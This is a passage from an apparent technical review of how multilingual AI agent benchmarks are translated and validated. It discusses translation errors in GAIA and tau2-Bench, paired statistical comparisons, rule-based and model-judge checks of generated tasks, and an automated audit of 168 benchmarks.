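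*Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this method, although it generates puzzles, not agent tasks. A program draws the numbers for a puzzle and inserts them into a text template in each of 14 languages, including English and Chinese, so the puzzles differ only in wording. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the templates, and native speakers reviewed them in ten languages. A mistake in a template would recur in every puzzle that uses it.

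Dobler and colleagues left out 10 of the 104 original puzzle types, such as turning one English word into another by changing a letter at a time. They reworded 14 types to avoid grammar that doesn't carry over between languages, for example by writing "tiger: 3" instead of "3 tigers". The rewording made the versions easier to match but the English less natural.

No study seems to have compared the three methods on the same tasks. Most agent benchmarks with both English and Chinese instructions rely on translation, so there is hardly any evidence about instruction pairs that a generator writes in one call, as it does when a template has two language fields.

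### How translation broke GAIA's tasks

*GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, April 2026) gives the most detailed account of translation faults in agent tasks. It reviews machine translations of GAIA, a benchmark of English questions that an agent answers by searching the web, reading files and doing calculations. The checker compares the agent's short answer with a key, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation. The translations came from an earlier project, MAPS, and Kim and colleagues reviewed 165 translated questions and their answers in each of five languages: Arabic, German, Hindi, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese.

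| Language | What the task needed | What the translation contained | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | The answer CUB, the Olympic code for Cuba | The Arabic word for a lion cub | The checker rejects the correct code |
| German | The answer Td5, German notation for a rook move (*Turm* is a rook) | Rd5, the English notation | The checker rejects a correct German answer |
| German | A question in German | A question in Italian that included the answer, "Honolulu, Quincy" | An agent can copy the answer |
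| Korean | A riddle with all its text reversed | Ordinary Korean around the English clue "tfel" | The riddle is easier to read |
| Korean | A question a Korean user might ask about returning bottles on a road trip | American highways and imperial units | The task is solvable but implausible |

The two faulty answer keys need opposite corrections, since the country code has to stay as it is and the chess move has to change. A rule to translate all answers, or none, would therefore break some tasks. The riddle's translation was fluent but made the task easier.

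Kim and colleagues looked for such faults in three stages. Simple rules checked whether the text was in the right language, whether the question contained the answer, and whether numbers and web addresses had been preserved. Each model judge then answered one yes/no question about fluency, accuracy, the match between question and answer, or cultural fit. Finally, a bilingual linguist reviewed each task alongside these results and marked every kind of problem they found. A second linguist and a machine learning researcher reviewed the outcome.

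The linguists first attended training calls that emphasized whether a task worked more than how well it read. Kim and colleagues worried about fluency bias, in which reviewers assume that well-written text is also correct.

### Scores before and after the corrections

The reviewers changed at least 81% of the tasks in every language, and every Hindi task. Three models then attempted the machine-translated and the corrected versions, with the following success rates.

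| Language | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 32.1% → 47.3% | 34.6% → 52.1% | 32.1% → 49.1% |
| German | 47.3% → 63.6% | 49.7% → 66.7% | 49.7% → 66.7% |
| Hindi | 34.6% → 60.0% | 38.2% → 63.6% | 29.7% → 62.4% |
| Korean | 33.3% → 62.4% | 34.6% → 64.8% | 33.3% → 58.8% |
| Portuguese | 47.3% → 58.2% | 48.5% → 65.5% | 49.1% → 63.0% |
| English original | 66.7% | 73.9% | 79.4% |

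The corrections raised scores by between 10.9 points (GPT-5.4 in Portuguese) and 32.7 points (Claude Opus 4.6 in Hindi), or 18 to 54 of the 165 tasks. These gains are too large and consistent to be luck. In Korean, the corrections closed 87% of the gap between GPT-5.4's Korean and English scores, so anyone who saw only the first Korean score would have badly underestimated the agent.

The remaining gaps are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 scored 3.1 points lower in German than in English, a difference of five tasks that could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 30.3 points lower in Arabic. The cause could be weaker Arabic, less information on the web in Arabic, leftover errors, or the attached files, which stayed in English.

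Some of the gain may also come from changes other than corrected translations. For the bottle question, the reviewers put in Korean roads, metric units and a Korean recycling reward, and changed the date to one when that reward existed. The new version suits a Korean user better, but it is a different problem and may be easier or harder than the English one. Kim and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty the same by having reviewers work through the solution. Linguists who rewrite a question may also make it clearer than the original. Giving the English questions a similar review would show how much the clearer wording matters.

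Kim and colleagues also measured how often Gemini 3.1 Pro's result flipped, from failure to success or the reverse, on tasks with each kind of problem. The flip rate was 67.9% where the linguists had flagged a mismatch between question and answer, about half for cultural fit, accuracy and difficulty, and 40.6% for fluency. They conclude that developers with a small budget should fix answers and cultural references before style.

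This advice is sensible, since a wrong answer key can fail an agent that completed the task correctly. But the flip rates are only correlations. A task can have several flags, so a flip caused by a wrong answer key may also count toward the flip rate for fluency. The rates also have no baseline, because nobody measured how often Gemini's result changes when it attempts the same unedited task twice.

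That baseline could be substantial. Gemini's average gain over the five languages was 21 points. If the tasks flagged for fluency improved by the same amount, a flip rate of 40.6% would mean that about 31% of them went from failure to success and 10% from success to failure. Better wording shouldn't cause many new failures, so chance or changes to the tasks probably account for some of the flips.

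All three researchers work for LILT, a company that sells translation and benefits if developers decide that machine translation needs expert review. That is a reason to want another group to repeat the measurement of the gains, but not to doubt the Arabic lion cub example, which anyone can check.

### Solvability in six languages

Those five languages didn't include Chinese, but a study of customer-service tasks did. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to translate τ²-Bench into Mandarin Chinese, Vietnamese, Filipino, Thai and Indonesian.

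Their system handles accepted answers well. When an agent enters a translated value, such as a cabin class in Chinese, a program converts it to the English original before running the tool. It also converts the final records to English before the checker compares them, so the same checker works for every language.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for tasks that translation might have broken by running each task nine times, three times each with GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2.5. They counted a task as solvable if at least one run succeeded.

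| Tasks | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Filipino | Thai | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 92.0% | 96.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| Retail (114) | 95.6% | 90.4% | 91.2% | 85.1% | 83.7% | 82.5% |
| Telecom (114) | 100% | 100% | 94.7% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 95.6% |

The Chinese version came closest to the English one. In Chinese, the agents solved two more airline tasks and six fewer retail tasks than in English.

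Checking whether a task can be solved reveals only severe damage. If a mistranslation lowered an agent's success rate on a task from 80% to 20%, there would still be an 87% chance (1 − 0.8⁹) that at least one of nine runs succeeded. A task that no run solves also may not be broken, because an agent with a 10% chance of success per run has a 39% chance of failing all nine.

Nguyen and colleagues inspected 16 translated tasks that agents had solved only in English, and mostly blamed the agents for leaving out steps. The steps they mention, such as adding mobile data to a customer's plan, all belong to telecom tasks, and the telecom gaps in the table also total 16 tasks, so the researchers don't seem to have inspected the larger gaps in retail and airline tasks.

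### Auditing the translations

Nguyen and colleagues also audited the translations. A program compared names, numbers and identifiers in 11,416 pairs of original and translated text, and a model reviewed 974 of the pairs for meaning. Native speakers then read between 167 and 254 passages in each language. Of the 200 Chinese passages, they found 161 fine, 38 with minor problems and one with a major problem, meaning one that could change the correct action or result. An Indonesian translation with a major problem confused a gift card with a credit card.

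A language passed the audit if its sample had few enough major problems to make an overall rate of 5% unlikely. If 5% of all the Chinese passages had major problems, a random sample of 200 would contain about ten, and five or fewer would turn up less than 5% of the time. The Chinese sample had one, well below five. However, some of the passages weren't randomly chosen. The 5% rate is also a share of passages rather than tasks, and a single task can depend on many passages, so the share of tasks with a major error could be higher.

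Inconsistency was the most common fault the audit found. In the Chinese version, 615 of the 2,978 products in customers' orders (about 21%) had a different name in the shop's catalog. An agent asked to exchange an item might not find it in the catalog, even though both names are reasonable translations.

The audit led to 2,894 corrections, but the published scores come from the uncorrected version. The mismatched names are a plausible cause of the low retail scores, since retail was the domain where all three agents did worst once everything was in another language, but they don't explain the differences between languages. Vietnamese had the most mismatches (820) and the highest retail solvability of the five languages, while Filipino had the fewest (140) but a solvability of only 85.1%.

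### Names that have to match

Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *BABELARENA*, tried to prevent this kind of inconsistency. They translated 699 tasks from four agent benchmarks, one of them Claw-Eval, to cover 23 languages. Claude Opus 4.8 first traces every piece of text that the benchmark reads and sorts it into three groups:

- text to keep exactly, such as identifiers and tool names
- text to translate freely, such as instructions
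- text to translate once and reuse everywhere, such as product names

Qwen 3.7 Plus then translates the text. Three models run the same actions in the original and translated versions and report any differences. People decide which reports warrant a correction.

Kuang and colleagues compared this method with simpler ones on 40 tasks adapted into Chinese. A broken reference is a name or value that no longer matches the rest of the task. A behavior mismatch means equivalent actions lead to different results.

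| Method | Tasks with broken references | Tasks with mismatched behavior | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate every field separately | 8 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Reuse translations of shared names | 3 | 1 | 1.78 |
| Also verify, review and correct | 1 | 0 | 3.35 |

Reusing the names removed most of the broken references for less than twice the cost. The evidence for the last step is weaker because it comes from only three tasks. Finding no mismatches in 40 tasks is also consistent with a true mismatch rate of up to about 7%.

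Raters also scored 200 translated texts per language from 1 to 5. The average was 4.28 for the seven languages with the most training data, which include English and Chinese. Two groups of less common languages averaged 4.02 and 3.91. But human experts rated the first group and GPT-5.6 Sol rated the other two, so the difference may come from the raters. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the three models that had checked the translations earlier.

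An average can also hide serious errors. A score of 4.28 could mean that most texts have small flaws, or that 82% are perfect and 18% are unusable. A developer would learn more from the share of texts rated 1 or 2, because under the scoring guide a text with an error that changes an essential requirement gets at most a 2.

Some text also stayed untranslated. VitaBench, one of the four benchmarks, was originally in Chinese. Gemini 3.7 Flash classified 1,600 failed VitaBench runs in English, Chinese, Thai and Tamil, and was instructed to treat untranslated Chinese in a tool's output as a fault of the benchmark, not the agent. Kuang and colleagues don't report how many such cases there were. An agent working in Tamil that receives Chinese search results has a harder task than one working in Chinese, even if the Tamil instruction is good.

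The search function in a set of shopping tasks had a similar effect. It ranks products by the words they share with the query, so a query with different wording or in the wrong script may find nothing. In the less common languages, 54% to 69% of searches returned nothing, compared with 6% to 17% in English. For one task, Qwen 3.8 Max needed five searches in English and 158 in Telugu to find the same four products. The agent contributed to this by starting with English phrases, but English-speaking users wouldn't have had the problem.

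### Automated translation scores

Reading every translation takes a lot of work, so developers would like a program to score them. Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026), in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, studied such scores on EU20, a collection of five question-answering benchmarks that DeepL translated into 20 European languages. EU20 contains no agent tasks and no Chinese.

The main metric, xCOMET-XXL, is a neural network that compares a translation with its source and scores it from 0 to 1. The median score was 0.97 to 0.98 for ARC, a set of short science questions, but only 0.42 to 0.65 for HellaSwag, in which a model picks the best continuation of a passage. In a separate check, three language models marked errors in the translations, and a majority marked none in 72.6% of the ARC items and 19.3% of the HellaSwag items. Because both checks rank the datasets in the same order, the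 scores seem reliable enough to show which dataset needs attention first.

These scores are less suited to accepting or rejecting single tasks. Longer translations tended to score lower, with rank correlations between length and score as low as about −0.75 for German HellaSwag. A fixed threshold would therefore reject long tasks more often than short ones, and agent tasks are often long.

The metric also gave unedited DeepL translations of MMLU, a set of exam questions, higher scores than human-edited ones in all five languages compared. In Romanian, the median was 0.93 for DeepL and 0.88 for the edited translations. The editors had started from Google Translate output, so DeepL's versions could really be better. But Thellmann and colleagues suspect that DeepL's phrasing happens to suit the metric. If so, a developer who picked translations by score might discard the human corrections.

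A score that compares two texts also can't show whether a checker still works. "Rd5" is the same text in both languages, so only someone who knows German chess notation would see the problem. Simple structural checks can be more useful. Thellmann and colleagues found that 327 of HellaSwag's 10,042 validation questions had an empty answer option in at least one language, a fault that translating the rest fluently can't fix.

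Making a translation sound more natural doesn't always change the results. In *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, Lin, Liu and Li (2026) had a model rewrite Chinese translations of English questions in more natural Chinese, without changing the content or the answers. Accuracy improved only on questions whose original translations had many traces of English phrasing. This fits the low flip rate for fluency in the GAIA review, although neither study tested instructions that a generator wrote from a persona.

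### Comparing results pair by pair

It is better to compare the agent's results in the two languages within each pair of instructions than to compare its total scores, because this removes the effect of differences in difficulty between tasks.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 pairs, with these results:

| | Solved in Chinese | Failed in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in English | 60 | 12 |
| Failed in English | 4 | 24 |

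The agent scores 72% in English and 64% in Chinese. The 84 pairs with the same result in both languages don't help to tell which language is harder for it, so only the other 16 matter. If language made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to favor English or Chinese, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, is

p = 2 × (1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.08,

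where the numbers in brackets count the ways in which 12, 13, 14, 15 or all 16 of the pairs can favor English. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. A gap of eight points on 100 pairs is therefore suggestive, but many researchers would want a p below 0.05 before they called it a real difference. With 200 pairs and the same proportions (24 to 8), p would be about 0.007.

Pairing makes a small benchmark more informative. If two separate sets of 100 tasks had produced 72% and 64%, the standard error of the gap would be 6.6 percentage points. For the 100 pairs it is 3.9, because a task that is hard for an agent in one language is usually hard for it in the other.

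The test assumes that the pairs are independent, so near-copies of one task would make p too small. It also uses only one run per instruction, so an agent can fail by chance in one language and succeed in the other. Running each instruction several times and comparing the success rates within each pair reduces this noise. Giving the agent the English instruction twice would show how often two runs differ by chance alone.

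### A weaker agent or a worse translation

A low p-value would make chance an unlikely reason for the gap, but it would not show whether the cause was faulty translation or an agent that is worse at Chinese. Suppose the agent is equally good in both languages, but translation errors have made 11% of the Chinese tasks impossible. By the score formula for faulty tasks, its Chinese score would be 0.89 × 72%, or about 64%. If every translation were perfect and the agent were worse at Chinese, its score could also be 64%, with the same 12 and 4 pairs in the table.

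Tests without agents have the same problem. In *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), very small models trained on French scored 86.0% on grammar questions written in French and 76.3% on similar questions translated from English. Someone who used only the translated questions would have underestimated the models' French.

Customer-service tasks have a third possible cause, because another model plays the user. If that model leaves out a condition when writing in Thai, a good agent can fail the task. In SEATauBench, a model judge found serious errors in 21% of the simulated user's conversations in English and in 23% to 31% of those in the fully translated versions.

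Developers can still narrow down the cause. A bilingual reviewer could read the 16 pairs whose results differ, including the four where the English version may be faulty. Developers can also compare several agents. If agents from different companies all solve the English version of a task and fail the Chinese one, the translation is the first thing to check. That pattern wouldn't prove the translation is wrong, since all the agents may have learned less from Chinese text than from English.

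The strongest check is to correct the suspected error and run the agent again, changing nothing else. The GAIA review did something like this but often changed several things at once.

It also helps to translate one part of the task at a time. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, agents had an average success rate of 62% in English and 61% when only the conversation was in another language. The rate fell to 51% (58% in Chinese) when the tool descriptions, policies and database were translated too. Most of the loss therefore came from the environment, not the user's request. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* describes a finer version, in which only the policy, only the tool descriptions or only the error messages are in Chinese. Another version adds redundant text to the Chinese prompt to make it as long as the English one, so that length can't explain a difference in results.

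### Writing tasks in each language from the start

Developers can have people or models write the tasks in each language instead of translating them. The tasks then fit the language better, but scores are harder to compare across languages without matching pairs.

For *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026), programmers wrote coding tasks in their own languages, based on problems they had met at work. The benchmark, also from LILT, has 30 tasks in each of ten languages, including Chinese. The tasks depend on local knowledge that a user wouldn't think to explain, such as how many columns a Japanese character takes up on a screen. An AI agent created about 10% of the tasks, and people approved the ideas and reviewed the results. Reviewers rejected about a quarter of all the tasks they saw.

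Scores for different languages in this benchmark aren't comparable, because the tasks differ. For example, 19 of the 30 Chinese tasks are in the category "cultural and other", compared with seven of the Arabic ones. But every task's instruction also has an English translation, and a model judge (Gemini 3 Flash) checks that it matches the original. These pairs are made by translating into English, whereas the usual direction is from English.

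For three of the languages, the researchers ran the same tasks with the instruction in that language and in English, leaving the data and checker unchanged. Switching to English changed the success rate by at most seven points for all three models tested, and by less than five points in six of the nine comparisons. The instruction's language seems to matter little for these models when the two versions match well, which agrees with the one-point drop in SEATauBench.

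With 30 tasks per language, seven points is only about two tasks, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The English was also the translation here, so any translation errors would have lowered the English scores and could have hidden a disadvantage for the native language.

*WorldBench* is closer to generated persona tasks. In each of its eight settings (seven languages, with separate American and British versions of English), people wrote 20 personas and 80 tasks, and a model added 30 more personas and at least 150 more tasks. Reviewers born and living in the relevant country then checked whether the tasks suited the persona and the place, and whether the files contained enough information to solve them. The final set has 200 tasks per setting.

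The developers gave every setting a similar mix of topics, applications and solution lengths, but no task has a counterpart in another language. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.4% in American English and 38.6% in Chinese. With 200 tasks in each language, this gap of almost 20 points is about four standard errors, so it isn't chance. But the Chinese tasks may be harder, and the developers warn against treating the gap as an effect of language.

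Comparing models that attempted the same tasks partly solves this problem. From American English to Chinese, GPT-5 dropped by 18.6 points and Qwen-3-32B by 12.5. If the Chinese tasks were harder by the same amount for every model, the roughly six-point gap would reflect differences in how well the two models handle Chinese. The comparison still doesn't show how much of the 12.5-point drop comes from the tasks.

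Local conventions are another reason why the settings differ. In one French task, the agent has to report a travel allowance of 42.56 euros, and the checker accepts only "42,56", with the decimal comma used in France. An agent that wrote a decimal point would fail despite correct arithmetic. A French treasurer might well prefer the comma, but the instruction doesn't mention it. An agent used to English conventions wouldn't have this problem in an English task. Among the failures the developers inspected, using conventions from the wrong place accounted for 6.8% in English and 26.9% in Chinese.

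Whether translated tasks are a good substitute for native ones depends on the subject. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) examined this for question answering, with 29 models in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Scores on translated MMLU questions helped predict scores on native tests that cover similar school subjects, even after accounting for a model's size and its command of the language. They did not help predict scores on a test of facts about Sweden. By analogy, a translated request to reschedule a meeting may be a fair test of an agent for Chinese users, but a translated request to file an American tax return probably isn't.

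A developer who wants both kinds of evidence could keep matched pairs for comparing languages and a separate set of native tasks for judging how well an agent serves Chinese users. Averaging the two scores would make it impossible to tell whether a low result came from the agent's Chinese or from harder tasks.

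## Checks by rules and by model judges

A developer can find many faulty tasks before any agent attempts them. A program can apply fixed rules to each task, or a model judge can read the task and look for problems. Rules give the same result every time but only catch faults that somebody has defined exactly. Model judges can catch faults that nobody anticipated, but they also make mistakes.

### Rules for a single task

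These four rules would each catch some faults in the clinic task and miss others.

| Rule | Fault it would catch | Fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every required field has content | There is no Chinese instruction | The Chinese field contains an instruction for another task |
| Everything the instruction mentions exists | The calendar has no staff meeting on Thursday | The calendar has two staff meetings on Thursday |
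| The instruction doesn't contain the answer | The instruction mentions Tuesday at 14:00 | An empty calendar entry at that hour has the title "New time for staff meeting" |
| Numbers and links match in both languages | One instruction has four dentists and the other has five | One instruction asks for the earliest hour and the other for the latest |

Rules can also reject sound tasks. If the correct answer to a task were 4, a rule that searches the instruction for a leaked answer would match "4 March". A program that compares numerals might reject 下午两点 as a translation of "2 pm", but it could avoid this by converting both to 14:00 first. Links are easier to compare, although a rule that requires identical links would reject a Chinese instruction that correctly links to the Chinese version of a page.

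Because rules take almost no compute to run, a developer can apply them to every task and again after each rewrite. The review of GAIA's translations also began with such rules, before any model or linguist read the tasks.

### SynthCorp: checking answers against a log

Rules can check more if the developer knows how the data was made. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes tasks for data agents, which answer business questions by querying databases and reading documents. Language models, mainly Gemini 4 Argon, simulate a company's history day by day. In one example, a coffee shop starts recording customers' milk choices on the third day. The system keeps an old copy of the sales table, adds a column to the current table, and writes a memo about the change. It also records each operation in a log that the tested agent never sees. The benchmark has 256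 tasks in seven simulated companies.

The reference solution for each task is a database query. The system keeps a task only if the query runs and returns a result, the question doesn't name the tables or columns needed to answer it, and the agent can find evidence of whatever makes the task difficult. For the milk question, this evidence could be the memo or the empty cells in older rows. The system also drops identical questions with different answers.

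It then compares each query with the log in four ways:

| Requirement | Coffee-shop example |
|---|---|
| The answer agrees with the record of what the system wrote | A count of milk choices covers only sales after the change |
| The query reads current tables, not old copies | It uses the current sales table |
| The query's conditions match the rules that produced the data | It leaves out free staff drinks if the shop's policy does |
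| Extra rows in an old copy don't change the answer | Invented sales in the old table don't affect revenue |

For the last test, a program duplicates the database, inserts invented rows into the old copy of each table, and runs the query again. If the answer changes, the query depends on data it should ignore. In the clinic task, one could book the receptionist on Tuesday at 14:00 and recalculate the answer. The answer should not change, because only the dentists have to be free.

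A query that ignored the data and always returned the same number would pass this test too, so a developer also needs to check that a relevant change to the data changes the answer. For example, booking one of the dentists on Tuesday at 14:00 should change it. For tasks that combine several difficulties, SynthCorp runs a similar check by removing the corresponding parts of the query one at a time and confirming that each removal changes the result.

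The system discards any task that fails one of the four comparisons and labels the others by how well it could confirm the answer:

- **Log-verified** means that at least one comparison directly confirms the answer.
- **Corroborated** means that the answer agrees only with a hint attached to the simulated event.
- **Unverified** means that no comparison applied.

These labels are useful because they separate tasks that no test could examine from tasks that passed. But unverified tasks stay in the benchmark, so a developer who adopts the labels should publish the number of tasks under each label and compare agents' scores across the labels. Even a log-verified answer may not fit the question. For example, a query can use the right table and conditions but calculate last month's revenue when the question asks for this month's.

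For the combined tasks, SynthCorp also checks the wording. One model turns the query's specification into a question, and a second model turns the question back into a specification. SynthCorp keeps the question only if the two specifications match. A developer could check the clinic's instructions in a similar way, by having a model list the conditions in each language and comparing both lists with the checker.

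### What the rules missed in the simulated companies

Zhang and colleagues also checked the simulated companies themselves. They used a program to check for nine kinds of error and a model judge, Claude Opus 5.5, to check for five others. In the six smaller companies, the program found no errors. The judge found violations of 6.2% of the required relationships within the data, for example where the simulation drew two related values independently. It also found faults in 3.6% of the operations in the simulation programs, mostly because a generated document contradicted the data.

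According to Zhang and colleagues, these errors don't affect the reference answers, because each query runs on the finished database. This keeps the answers consistent with the database, but an agent could still fail if it relied on a document that gives the wrong meaning for a status code.

### Asking a model to accept or reject a task

The simplest model judge takes a task and outputs "accept" or "reject". Others give a score, and a program applies a threshold, such as 0.7 in DeepResearchEval's filter. A single overall score is hard to act on because 8 out of 10 could mean clumsy wording or a wrong answer key in an otherwise excellent task.

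The alternative is to ask several narrow questions. For the clinic task, one could be, "Is there an hour before Tuesday at 14:00 when all four dentists are free? If so, name it." A program or a person can check the reply against the calendar, which isn't possible with a score.

SynthCorp's judge works in two passes. In the first, it lists possible errors and quotes both the evidence and the requirement they violate. In the second, it asks four questions about each one:

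1. Does the quoted evidence exist word for word?
2. Does the quoted requirement really demand this?
3. Does the error fit the definition of its type?
4. Would it change the answer to a question or break a stated relationship in the data?

A simple text search could answer the first question, which would save the judge from having to check its own quotations.

Narrow questions have a cost, because false alarms add up. Suppose that a judge asks k questions about a sound task, wrongly objects to each with probability a, and makes these mistakes independently. If one objection is enough to reject the task, the probability of rejecting it is

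1 − (1 − a)ᵏ.

If a judge answers ten questions about a sound task, each with an independent 3% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%. The second pass in SynthCorp should reduce this problem, since it can withdraw an objection. Narrow questions can also miss faults that none of them cover, such as a reminder for a graduation ceremony that is already over. Ending with an open question about whether the user would want the result could help.

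There is little direct evidence about which approach works better for agent tasks. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* reports that its BenchMaker system caught more errors when the generator checked each part of a question while writing it than when it checked the finished question. But the two setups differ in the timing of the check as well as its scope.

### A judge influenced by the length of its reasoning

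The same researchers found that a judge's scores can depend on things unrelated to quality. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rate problems in MATH, a human-written collection of math problems, from 0 to 1 on answer correctness and relevance to the subject. They assumed every problem deserved full marks on both, so the scores shouldn't have varied with a problem's length or difficulty.

Longer and harder problems tended to score lower on correctness and higher on relevance. The researchers traced both effects to the length of the judge's reasoning. They suggest that a longer analysis gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, which lowers the correctness score, and contains more words about the subject, which raises the relevance score. When they held the length of the reasoning constant, the other effects were no longer statistically significant. They got similar results with Qwen Plus as the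 judge.

They used regression to remove this bias when comparing generators. The model for generator i is

average score = βᵢ + β_len × length of the judge's reasoning + ε,

where βᵢ is the generator's adjusted score, β_len is the effect of length, and ε is an offset that sets the score of the human-written benchmark to 1. For example, suppose that two generators average 0.90 and 0.86, that the judge writes 400 more words per question for the second, and that each word lowers the score by 0.0001. The extra words explain 0.04 points, which is the whole gap.

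The bias was small. The correlations with the correctness score were no stronger than about −0.11, so each factor explained only around 1% of the score's variation. The regression corrects the average for a whole benchmark, not the judge's decisions on individual questions. It could also remove real differences. A judge may write more about a question because the answer key is wrong, and adjusting for length would then make a faulty benchmark look better than it is.

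The adjusted score is relative to the human-written questions, so it isn't the share of correct answers, either. BenchMaker's language-understanding questions scored 1.032, slightly better than the human-written ones under this judge.

### What 80 items can establish

The researchers also reviewed 80 of BenchMaker's questions by hand. They found six faulty ones, three with wrong answers and three with confusing wording. The judge flagged five questions, including three of the six faulty ones.

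| | Faulty according to people | Sound according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 3 | 2 |
| Passed by the judge | 3 | 72 |

Recall is the share of faulty items that the judge flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. Here they are

recall = 3 / 6 = 50%, and precision = 3 / 5 = 60%.

Removing the five flagged questions would leave three faulty ones out of 75, so the share of faulty questions would fall from 7.5% to 4%.

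The recall and precision estimates are very uncertain because they depend on so few faulty questions. The 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 88% for recall and 15% to 95% for precision. The data does rule out random flagging, since five random flags would include at least three of the six faulty questions only about 0.2% of the time. Estimating a recall of about 50% to within ten percentage points would require roughly 100 faulty questions. At a fault rate of 7.5%, people would have to review about 1,300 questions to find that many.

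The judge and the reviewers agreed on 75 of the 80 questions, or 94%, but a judge that accepted every question would have agreed with the reviewers on 74. Developers who validate a judge should therefore report recall and precision, or at least a table like the one above, instead of the overall agreement.

### Judges that share the generator's mistakes

Many developers use a different model as the judge because they expect a judge similar to the generator to miss the same faults. If a generator misreads the American date 3/4 as 3 April, it may put the wrong date in the checker. A copy of the same model might then miss the error when reviewing the task.

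A model judge removes fewer faulty tasks when it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote them. Suppose that 10 of 100 tasks are faulty and that the judge never rejects a sound task. A judge that catches 80% of the faulty tasks leaves two out of 92, or about 2%. But if half of the faults come from a mistake that the judge also makes, it might miss all five of those and catch four of the other five. That leaves six faulty tasks out of 96, or about 6%.

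A model can still find some of its own mistakes. On a second reading, it may catch that it booked the same dentist twice, because this was a slip and not an error it would consistently repeat. BenchMaker's generator, GPT-4o mini, also improved its answer keys by checking its own work, as judged by o3-mini. However, OpenAI made both models, so they may share some of the same errors.

Using a judge from another company may not be enough, and giving the judge information that the generator didn't use may help more. One SynthCorp task asks how many customers of a coffee chain had Bronze status on August 21. On August 26 the chain changed some customers' status and overwrote the old values, although another table kept the history. The first answer key used the current values and gave 880 customers instead of the correct 826. Claude Opus 5.5 made the same mistake in all 12 attempts, so its answers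 would have seemed to confirm the key if a developer had used the model to check it. A panel of models found the error because it could consult the log, which showed the change on August 26.

### Decoys and pass rates

In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used rules and a model to check the personas in a benchmark of personal assistants. They had GPT-5.5 infer 200 users' preferences from more than a million records of social media activity, such as likes and skipped posts, and invent the rest of the users' digital lives.

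A long-term preference needs support from many separate events. Each explicit event, such as a like, counts for one point, and each implicit event, such as watching most of a video, counts for half a point. The threshold is 20 points for explicit evidence and 50 for implicit, so a preference based only on implicit events needs 100 of them. A program can enforce these thresholds, but a model has to decide whether each event supports the preference.

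The model also links preferences to deeper motivations and may accept a link just because it sounds plausible. Jiang and colleagues therefore mix in decoy preferences, which the model should reject.

Decoys matter because a high pass rate alone doesn't show that the items are good. If a share v of the items is sound, and the judge accepts a share a of the sound ones and b of the faulty ones, then

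pass rate = v × a + (1 − v) × b, which gives v = (pass rate − b) / (a − b).

Suppose that a judge passes 95% of all items and 99% of the sound ones. The share of items that are sound then depends on how often the judge accepts faulty ones. It is about 92% if the judge accepts half of the faulty items, but only about 56% if it accepts 90% of them.

An estimate of b from decoys is probably too low, because an unrelated preference is easier to reject than a subtle mistake. To estimate a and b for the faults a generator actually makes, people have to label a sample that includes items the judge passed. For agent tasks, a developer could likewise plant clinic tasks in which a dentist has a patient at 14:00 and count how many the judge rejects, but this wouldn't measure how often it detects an ambiguous request.

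### Automated Benchmark Auditing

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of a model judge on benchmark tasks. The judge is an agent that opens a task's files instead of reading everything in one prompt, and it audited 34,285 tasks from 168 published benchmarks. These include agent tasks, but many are questions with no tools or environment. The paper doesn't separate the results by whether people or models wrote the tasks.

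A first agent downloads each benchmark and writes a program that puts every task into a common format, with the instruction, the reference answer, and the locations of the solution, tests and environment. A second agent, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, then audits each task in a new session:

1. It reads the instruction and the reference solution to see which approach the solution takes.
2. It reads the tests to see what they accept.
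3. It looks for reasonable interpretations of the instruction that the tests would reject, and for wrong solutions that they would accept.
4. It reports each problem with the relevant file, an explanation and a suggested correction.

The rubric divides problems into those with the instruction, the environment and the evaluation. The agent rates how serious a problem is by estimating whether most of five competent developers would pass if they had only the instruction.

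| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The instruction is sufficient and the tests are fair |
| 1 (minor) | A competent developer could work out what the tests require, but some would choose another reasonable approach and fail |
| 2 (major) | No amount of expertise could fill the gap, or the tests check the wrong thing |

The rubric separates difficulty from ambiguity, so a hard task gets a 0 if its instruction is clear. Major problems also include tests that accept wrong answers, so they don't always make a task impossible.

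### What the audit found

The agent reported at least one major problem in 25.7% of the tasks, and only minor problems in another 15.1%.

| Subject | Tasks audited | Major problem | Only minor problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Images and text | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
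| Agents and tools | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Retrieval | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Programming | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Math | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |

In math and science, about two-thirds of the problems were in the instructions. In safety and retrieval, more than half were in the evaluation, which often relies on model judges or rubrics.

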